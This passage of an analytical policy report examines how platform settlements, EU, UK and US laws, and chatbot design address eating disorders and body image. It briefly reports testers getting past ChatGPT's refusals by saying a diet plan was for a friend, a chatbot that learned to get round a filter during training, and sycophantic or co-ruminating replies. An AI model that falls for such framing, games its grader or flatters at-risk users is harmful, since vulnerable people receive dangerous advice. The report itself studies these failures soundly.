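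A time limit does not change the mix of posts a person sees. Someone who goes from three hours a day to two will see about a third fewer posts of every kind, including those from friends.

Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The evidence supports this, though Meta would obviously like its rivals to face the same limits. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour per app, with two hours in total.

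It will be easier to check whether Meta complies than whether the changes help teenagers. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff and will publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states and courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years, but the settlement gives private individuals no new right to do so. The auditor will review whether Meta has made the changes, which wouldn't show whether teenagers feel any better about their bodies. Meta also announced an independent research foundation with access to data from consenting users, which could help show this, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed agreement.

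### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a general duty rather than a list of rules about features. They must assess the risks their systems create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. That would be about $11 billion if turnover in 2025 reached $186 billion, the most the company reportedly hoped for. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

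The Commission's November finding on the "rabbit hole effect" is more relevant to body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding also has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. In July, the Commission had also made a preliminary finding of addictive design against Instagram and Facebook.

None of this had forced TikTok to redesign its feed by the time of the November finding, the fifth preliminary finding against the company. Preliminary findings let a company respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) complains that there have been no far-reaching consequences yet, although the Commission could already intervene.

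In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design rules for the whole industry instead of quick fixes. Such rules would spare regulators from having to address the same problem with each company separately. But no one yet knows which designs help people with eating disorders, and a law that required chronological feeds, for example, might mandate the wrong design for years. It would be safer to require platforms to test changes on vulnerable users and publish the results.

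### Britain and the American states

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder in the category most harmful to children, along with pornography and content promoting suicide or self-harm. Services that children are likely to use must prevent them from encountering this content. The regulator, Ofcom, has been able to enforce this duty since July 2025. Eltaher and colleagues note that the Act also requires services to assess risks, provide complaints procedures and consider freedom of expression.

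Ordinary dieting and fitness videos mostly fall outside that definition, though they may make up much more of a vulnerable person's feed than the content it covers. The Act includes a duty for the largest platforms to offer adults tools for reducing eating disorder content. This is a weaker protection because someone who is ill has to want to use the tools.

California and New York passed laws in 2024 restricting personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Google and Meta challenged California's restrictions in November 2025. According to PPC Land, a federal judge ruled in August 2026, in a case about a California law, that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. In a separate case against Meta, a New Mexico court limited accounts held by under-18s to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, which is looser than the settlement's limit. Jackson describes legal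 challenges to similar state laws as having mixed results, with cases still pending in September.

### Speech, age checks and lost support

Critics argue that the states used the settlement to obtain changes that courts would strike down if a law required them, Jackson reports. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, said users may have no legal way to challenge it. She worries that the duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of posts about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

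The free speech objection is strongest against removing posts, which silences the person who posted and stops everyone else from seeing the post. Capping recommendations leaves posts up for anyone who looks for them, but someone still has to decide which posts the cap covers. Turning off autoplay doesn't require anyone to judge posts, so it raises the least concern about speech, though it may also help body image the least.

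Ruane also fears that age checks will force Meta to collect more data on all its users. The settlement requires Meta to delete data it collects only for age checks once it no longer needs that data, but a company can't identify teenagers without also examining adults. The checks will also miss some teenagers, since even a certified commercial method may classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3% of those aged 13 to 15, as adults. Those teenagers could lose every protection that depends on age. These protections also don't cover the many people whose eating disorders begin in adulthood. Dittmer reports that the Commission's November finding also covers vulnerable adults.

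Offering feed controls to everyone would avoid most of these problems, since no one would have to prove their age or disclose an illness. But few people change their default settings, and the most ill may be the least likely to. Stricter default settings for teenagers and optional controls for adults may be a reasonable compromise, provided the age checks collect as little data as possible.

Users are most likely to lose support when a rule groups helpful and harmful posts together. Meta's list of sensitive subjects includes both nutrition and personal experience of mental distress, and many recovery accounts post about these subjects. Limiting such posts could protect some girls from a stream of dieting advice but hide the main source of encouragement for others. Companies could reduce this risk by exempting accounts that a user follows, but that would also exempt any dieting accounts she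 follows. A trial of these limits should therefore count both the recovery posts and the harmful posts that users no longer see.

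## Proposed changes to chatbots

A platform can limit how many dieting posts it shows someone, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so its developers have to decide how it should treat people they know almost nothing about. Most proposals concern the chatbot's replies, how developers test and train the model, or users' ages. Most of the evidence so far is about whether replies and alerts work as intended, not whether users stay healthier.

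### One request from three users

A woman might ask a chatbot for a very strict meal plan to lose weight fast. She might reveal nothing else about herself, mention that she has an eating disorder, or say the plan is for a friend who has one.

A chatbot could refuse all three, but Wang and colleagues argue that refusals work poorly for this subject. A chatbot that rejected every question about food, exercise or looks would treat ordinary concerns as signs of illness and leave people without useful guidance. When they graded replies, they left flat refusals out of the safety score and gave full marks only to replies that avoided the risk and still engaged with the request. The table shows what such replies might look like here.

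| What the user reveals | What the chatbot declines | What it offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The severe plan | A question about what prompted the request, then moderate guidance if nothing suggests a problem |
| She has an eating disorder | Any weight-loss plan | Interest in how she is doing, and help contacting her treatment team or a helpline |
| A friend has an eating disorder | Any weight-loss plan for the friend | Advice on supporting the friend, and places where either of them could find help |

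Testers have got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying that the request was for a friend. The chatbot doesn't have to work out whether this is true, because the same reply is right either way. If the friend exists, the plan would go to someone with an eating disorder, and if she doesn't, it would probably go to someone who has reason to hide her own. A user who claims to be a doctor is harder to handle, because a real specialist could have a good reason to ask.

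Even when a user reveals nothing about themselves, a chatbot can decline to provide a severe weight-loss plan, since it would be a bad idea for almost anyone. It has to guess whether the user is vulnerable only when the request is milder, such as for ordinary weight-loss tips.

Adding a warning to the plan would not be enough. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for a disclaimer if harmful advice followed it. Winecoff and Klyman add that people with eating disorders often process information in biased ways, so they may not take a caveat as the developer intended.

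Specialists disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a distressed user. Richard Lopez, a psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that if a young person is venting and feeling terrible about themselves, the tool "should just stop working at that point". He was worried about co-rumination, in which two parties dwell on a problem together and make it feel worse. In an example from Winecoff and Klyman, ChatGPT first steered a user towards a broader view of body image, then encouraged more attention to the supposed flaw. A chatbot that continues such a conversation therefore also needs to be designed to change the subject at the right point.

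### How cautious a chatbot should be

For milder requests, developers have to weigh two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a user is at risk, *H* the harm of giving an at-risk user the ordinary answer, and *C* the cost of giving anyone else the cautious one. The cautious answer is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If an incautious reply harms someone at risk nine times as much as a needlessly cautious reply harms someone who isn't, the chatbot should be cautious with anyone whose chance of being at risk is above 10%. If a gentler cautious reply does only a third as much harm to people who aren't at risk, the threshold falls to about 3.6%, so the chatbot can be cautious with many more people.

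In this invented example, 10,000 people ask for ordinary weight-loss tips and 500 of them are at risk.

| Setting | At-risk users it catches | At-risk users it misses | Others it treats as at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 | 200 | 285 |
| Strict | 450 | 50 | 1,900 |

The strict setting flags 150 more at-risk users than the lenient one, but also 1,615 more ordinary users. Refusing to answer would turn those ordinary users away, while asking a friendly question first would delay each of them by a few seconds.

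This is harder with people in recovery, because a chatbot that won't discuss a food they fear could confirm the fear. No one has measured *H* or *C* well, so any threshold depends partly on the developer's opinion about which mistake is worse.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Wang and colleagues list fear of gaining weight, guilt after eating, and anxiety about eating with others among the cues that can suggest an eating disorder when nobody mentions one. Each is common among people without eating disorders, so a single cue is weak evidence.

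Several cues together are stronger evidence of risk than one. If 5% of users are at risk, a given user's odds of being at risk start at 1 to 19. Suppose each cue is twice as common among people at risk and the cues are otherwise unrelated. Each cue then doubles the odds, raising the chance from 5% to 9.5%, then 17%, then 30%. If each message contained one cue, a chatbot that judged messages separately would never get past 9.5%, while one that combined cues across messages would cross a 10% threshold at the second cue. Real cues tend to occur together, so the chance would rise more slowly.

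Winecoff and Klyman warn that detecting changes in users over a long period would require storing more data about them, and that emotion-detection software is unreliable. People with eating disorders may confide in a chatbot because it feels private, and some would be alarmed to learn that a company had recorded a guess about their illness. A developer could track cues only within a single conversation and then delete the guess. This would protect privacy better, but it would miss someone who gets slowly worse over months or who opens a new chat whenever the chatbot becomes cautious.

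### Tests written with clinicians

Many of the tests developers run on chatbots put eating disorders under self-harm, which can hide poor results on eating disorders. For example, if 50 of 1,000 self-harm questions are about eating disorders, a model that handles only 40% of those 50 well but 98% of the other 950 still scores about 95% overall. Reporting the 50 separately would reveal the problem.

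Clinicians wrote the conversations in MPACT-ED, the eating disorder part of the mPACT tests. According to Wang and colleagues, the conversations run over several messages and range from early symptoms to severe illness. Human evaluators judge whether the model detects the risk, how it rates the severity of that risk, and whether its guidance is appropriate. Judging these steps separately is useful because a model that misses the signs needs a different fix from one that detects them but gives poor advice.

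Winecoff and Klyman also want people in well-established recovery to help design tests. Those in recovery may know better than clinicians how someone comes across risky advice by accident, and which tricks people use to get it on purpose. A published test could teach those tricks to others, so Winecoff and Klyman advise considering this risk before releasing one. But if tests stay private, outsiders have to trust whoever ran them.

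### Training for something other than approval

A developer could stop training on users' ratings, or combine them with clinicians' ratings of the same replies. In another invented example, users give 0.9 out of 1 to a reply that encourages a diet and 0.5 to one that questions it. Clinicians give the same replies 0.1 and 0.8. If both groups' ratings count equally, the encouraging reply averages 0.5 and the questioning one 0.65, so training favours the questioning reply. The encouraging reply scores higher only if users' ratings make up more than about 64% of the total weight.

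Clinicians can't rate millions of replies, so the developer would have to train software to rate them as clinicians would. A chatbot may then learn to exploit the software's mistakes, much as the ticket-booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues got round a filter.

There is some experimental evidence that agreeable chatbots affect people, but it does not concern eating. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes a study that assigned 3,000 people to different groups. Those who received uncritical affirmation from a chatbot found later conversations with people more effortful and less satisfying. The commission suggests limiting chatbots' sycophancy by default. Winecoff and Klyman think chatbots that gently challenge users could help interrupt users' negative beliefs about themselves, much as therapists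 do. But warmth can make it easier for users to open up, and those who dislike being challenged can switch to a more agreeable product.

The commission also wants chatbots to be easy to leave. It suggests break reminders every two hours, usage summaries, and follow-up questions only for users who choose them. Making follow-up questions optional conflicts with the careful reply described above, which begins by asking what prompted the request. Questions lengthen a conversation whether they help the chatbot understand the user or just keep her online, so training should probably ignore session length rather than penalise it.

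### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the largest set of changes for young users. The product is a group of settings and filters within ChatGPT, not a separate app. OpenAI applies it to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, the safeguards make ChatGPT handle extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that every reply will be appropriate.

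ChatGPT can now notify a parent if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of an eating disorder. The notification gives only limited information, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that parents can't read the conversations. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but the parent is told if they do.

OpenAI has also begun publishing results of tests for under-18s, which cover eating disorders separately from self-harm. This deals with one of the specialists' complaints, but the company still chooses the questions and grades its own model.

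In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published on launch day, Torney and Radesky (the paediatrician who reviewed Meta's study of body-focused posts) welcomed OpenAI's commitments but asked for evidence of how well it detects teenagers who give a false age, how many families link their accounts, and how often alerts arrive late or not at all. They also pointed out that teenagers can make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which may draw them in emotionally even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings. Experts interviewed for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) said the company must first prove it can be trusted.

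The first outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), had discouraging results. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. When they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects triggered alerts. Across all the mental health conditions tested, ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute thought it should have made.

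Waiting for a pattern before alerting parents could sensibly avoid frightening them over one ambiguous remark. But when a teenager says outright that she has an eating disorder, that single message is strong evidence, and for the alerts to be useful, her parents shouldn't have to wait weeks to hear about it.

The age checks worked no better. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI's announcement may have referred only to the age given at registration, but most parents would not read it that way.

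The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Its summary gives no separate failure rate for eating disorders, so the test is better evidence about the alerts than about ChatGPT's advice on food.

OpenAI introduced the features to teenagers' accounts gradually. If it chose the order at random, it could compare teenagers who got them early with those who got them late to learn whether alerts lead to earlier treatment or just make teenagers stop confiding in the chatbot. If it didn't, it missed a chance to find this out with little extra effort.

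### Other developers' policies

JCOTS summarises what other large companies say they do. Meta says its AI characters should not discuss disordered eating with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways, or encourage or enable it. Parents can switch these characters off or see which topics their children discuss. Google prevents its chatbot from simulating intimacy or acting as a companion to under-18s, and under-13s need a parent to turn it on. Snap lets parents disable My AI.

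Of these three, only Meta's policy, as the commission describes it, mentions disordered eating. All three depend heavily on parents or on knowing a user's age, so they do little for adults. The commission also complains that companies often change their safeguards and reveal little about how well they work.

### JEM, a chatbot with prewritten replies

Another approach is to give people a chatbot built for the purpose. JEM, a rule-based chatbot, teaches users about body image and eating disorders and offers short exercises taken from psychotherapy. Like the original Tessa, it follows a script, so it can't invent diet advice, but it also can't answer most questions its designers didn't foresee.

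Sharp (2026) evaluated six months of real use in Australia and Canada. In a survey of 230 users aged 13 to 64, average satisfaction scores were 76.1 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada. Ease-of-use scores were 86.5 and 89.5, both "excellent" on the standard scale. Other users rated their mood and body satisfaction immediately before and after an exercise. Between 75 and 276 people rated each exercise this way, and the changes ranged from very small to large.

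Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who gave up on JEM after two minutes were presumably less likely to fill in a survey about it. The survey also had no control group. People may open JEM when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better ten minutes later whatever they did. In Kilby and Mickelson's experiment, body dissatisfaction fell even among people who watched travel videos. To show that JEM's content helps, a study would have to find more improvement after a JEM exercise than after an unrelated activity like this.

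The team that built JEM also ran its evaluation, which covered only a single session. The results justify a randomised trial but cannot replace one. After what happened to Tessa, a purpose-built chatbot also needs an agreement that nobody will change it without retesting it.

### Laws on chatbots

By the end of July 2026, American states had enacted 16 of the roughly 100 chatbot bills introduced that year, according to the Virginia commission. Congress had passed no law on chatbots. These are the state laws most relevant here.

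| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Protocol for suicide and self-harm; break reminders for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Time limits for minors; safety plans; alerts to parents about self-harm |
| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Protocol that must cover eating disorders; limits on manipulative engagement with minors |
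| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Protocol for suicide and self-harm; further help for users who remain suicidal |

California's SB 243 requires companies to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). A company could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't cover a request for a diet plan.

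An earlier version of the newer California law included measures to stop chatbots from encouraging disordered eating in children, giving them health advice or being overly sycophantic, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) mentions none of these measures in his account of the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. He reports that OpenAI supported the law and that companies could face liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. A general ban on health advice would have prevented many bad replies about dieting, but it would also have stopped chatbots from answering a girl who asked whether her symptoms were dangerous.

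Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) explicitly classifies eating disorders as a form of self-harm. Companies must refer users to crisis resources such as a suicide hotline, which is a poor match for someone with bulimia who isn't suicidal. The law also requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" by minors. The word "designed" could be a loophole, because sycophancy can arise in training without anyone intending it.

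*Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that individuals can sue under both states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes Washington's and California's definitions of a companion chatbot as broader than Oregon's, which focuses on a chatbot's behavior rather than its capabilities.

Some bills would have gone much further. GovBuddy's *AB 1064* describes a California bill against companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage disordered eating in children. The governor vetoed it. A Virginia bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were merely capable of encouraging eating disorders. Researchers have got some harmful replies from almost every model they have tested, so either standard, read strictly, could amount to a ban.

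### Acting on thin evidence

The Virginia commission accepts that there is little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population. Chatbots are new, most studies are small or short, and products change before researchers finish studying them. The commission still recommends legislation, partly because governments have regulated other unsafe products after serious harm to individuals, without waiting for proof of an effect on the whole population. It also argues that waiting may not produce better evidence, because companies hold most of the data. It cites social media, where voluntary promises largely failed and research was slow while harm continued.

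The argument for waiting is that untested rules can also do harm. Parents might respond badly to an alert, age checks collect personal data, and a company worried about lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse anything to do with food. Several of Winecoff and Klyman's specialists pointed out that some people use chatbots to recognise early symptoms or to explore getting help before they are ready to tell anyone. American courts may decide that some restrictions violate users' right to receive information.

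For eating disorders, the evidence that chatbots give dangerous advice is much stronger than the evidence that the advice makes people ill. This evidence justifies rules that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to publish separate test results for eating disorders and report serious incidents. It is weaker support for bans or compulsory alerts, which are better tried on some users first. The commission proposes reviewing the data after a year, but the review will be of little use for eating disorders if companies count them together with every other kind of self-harm.
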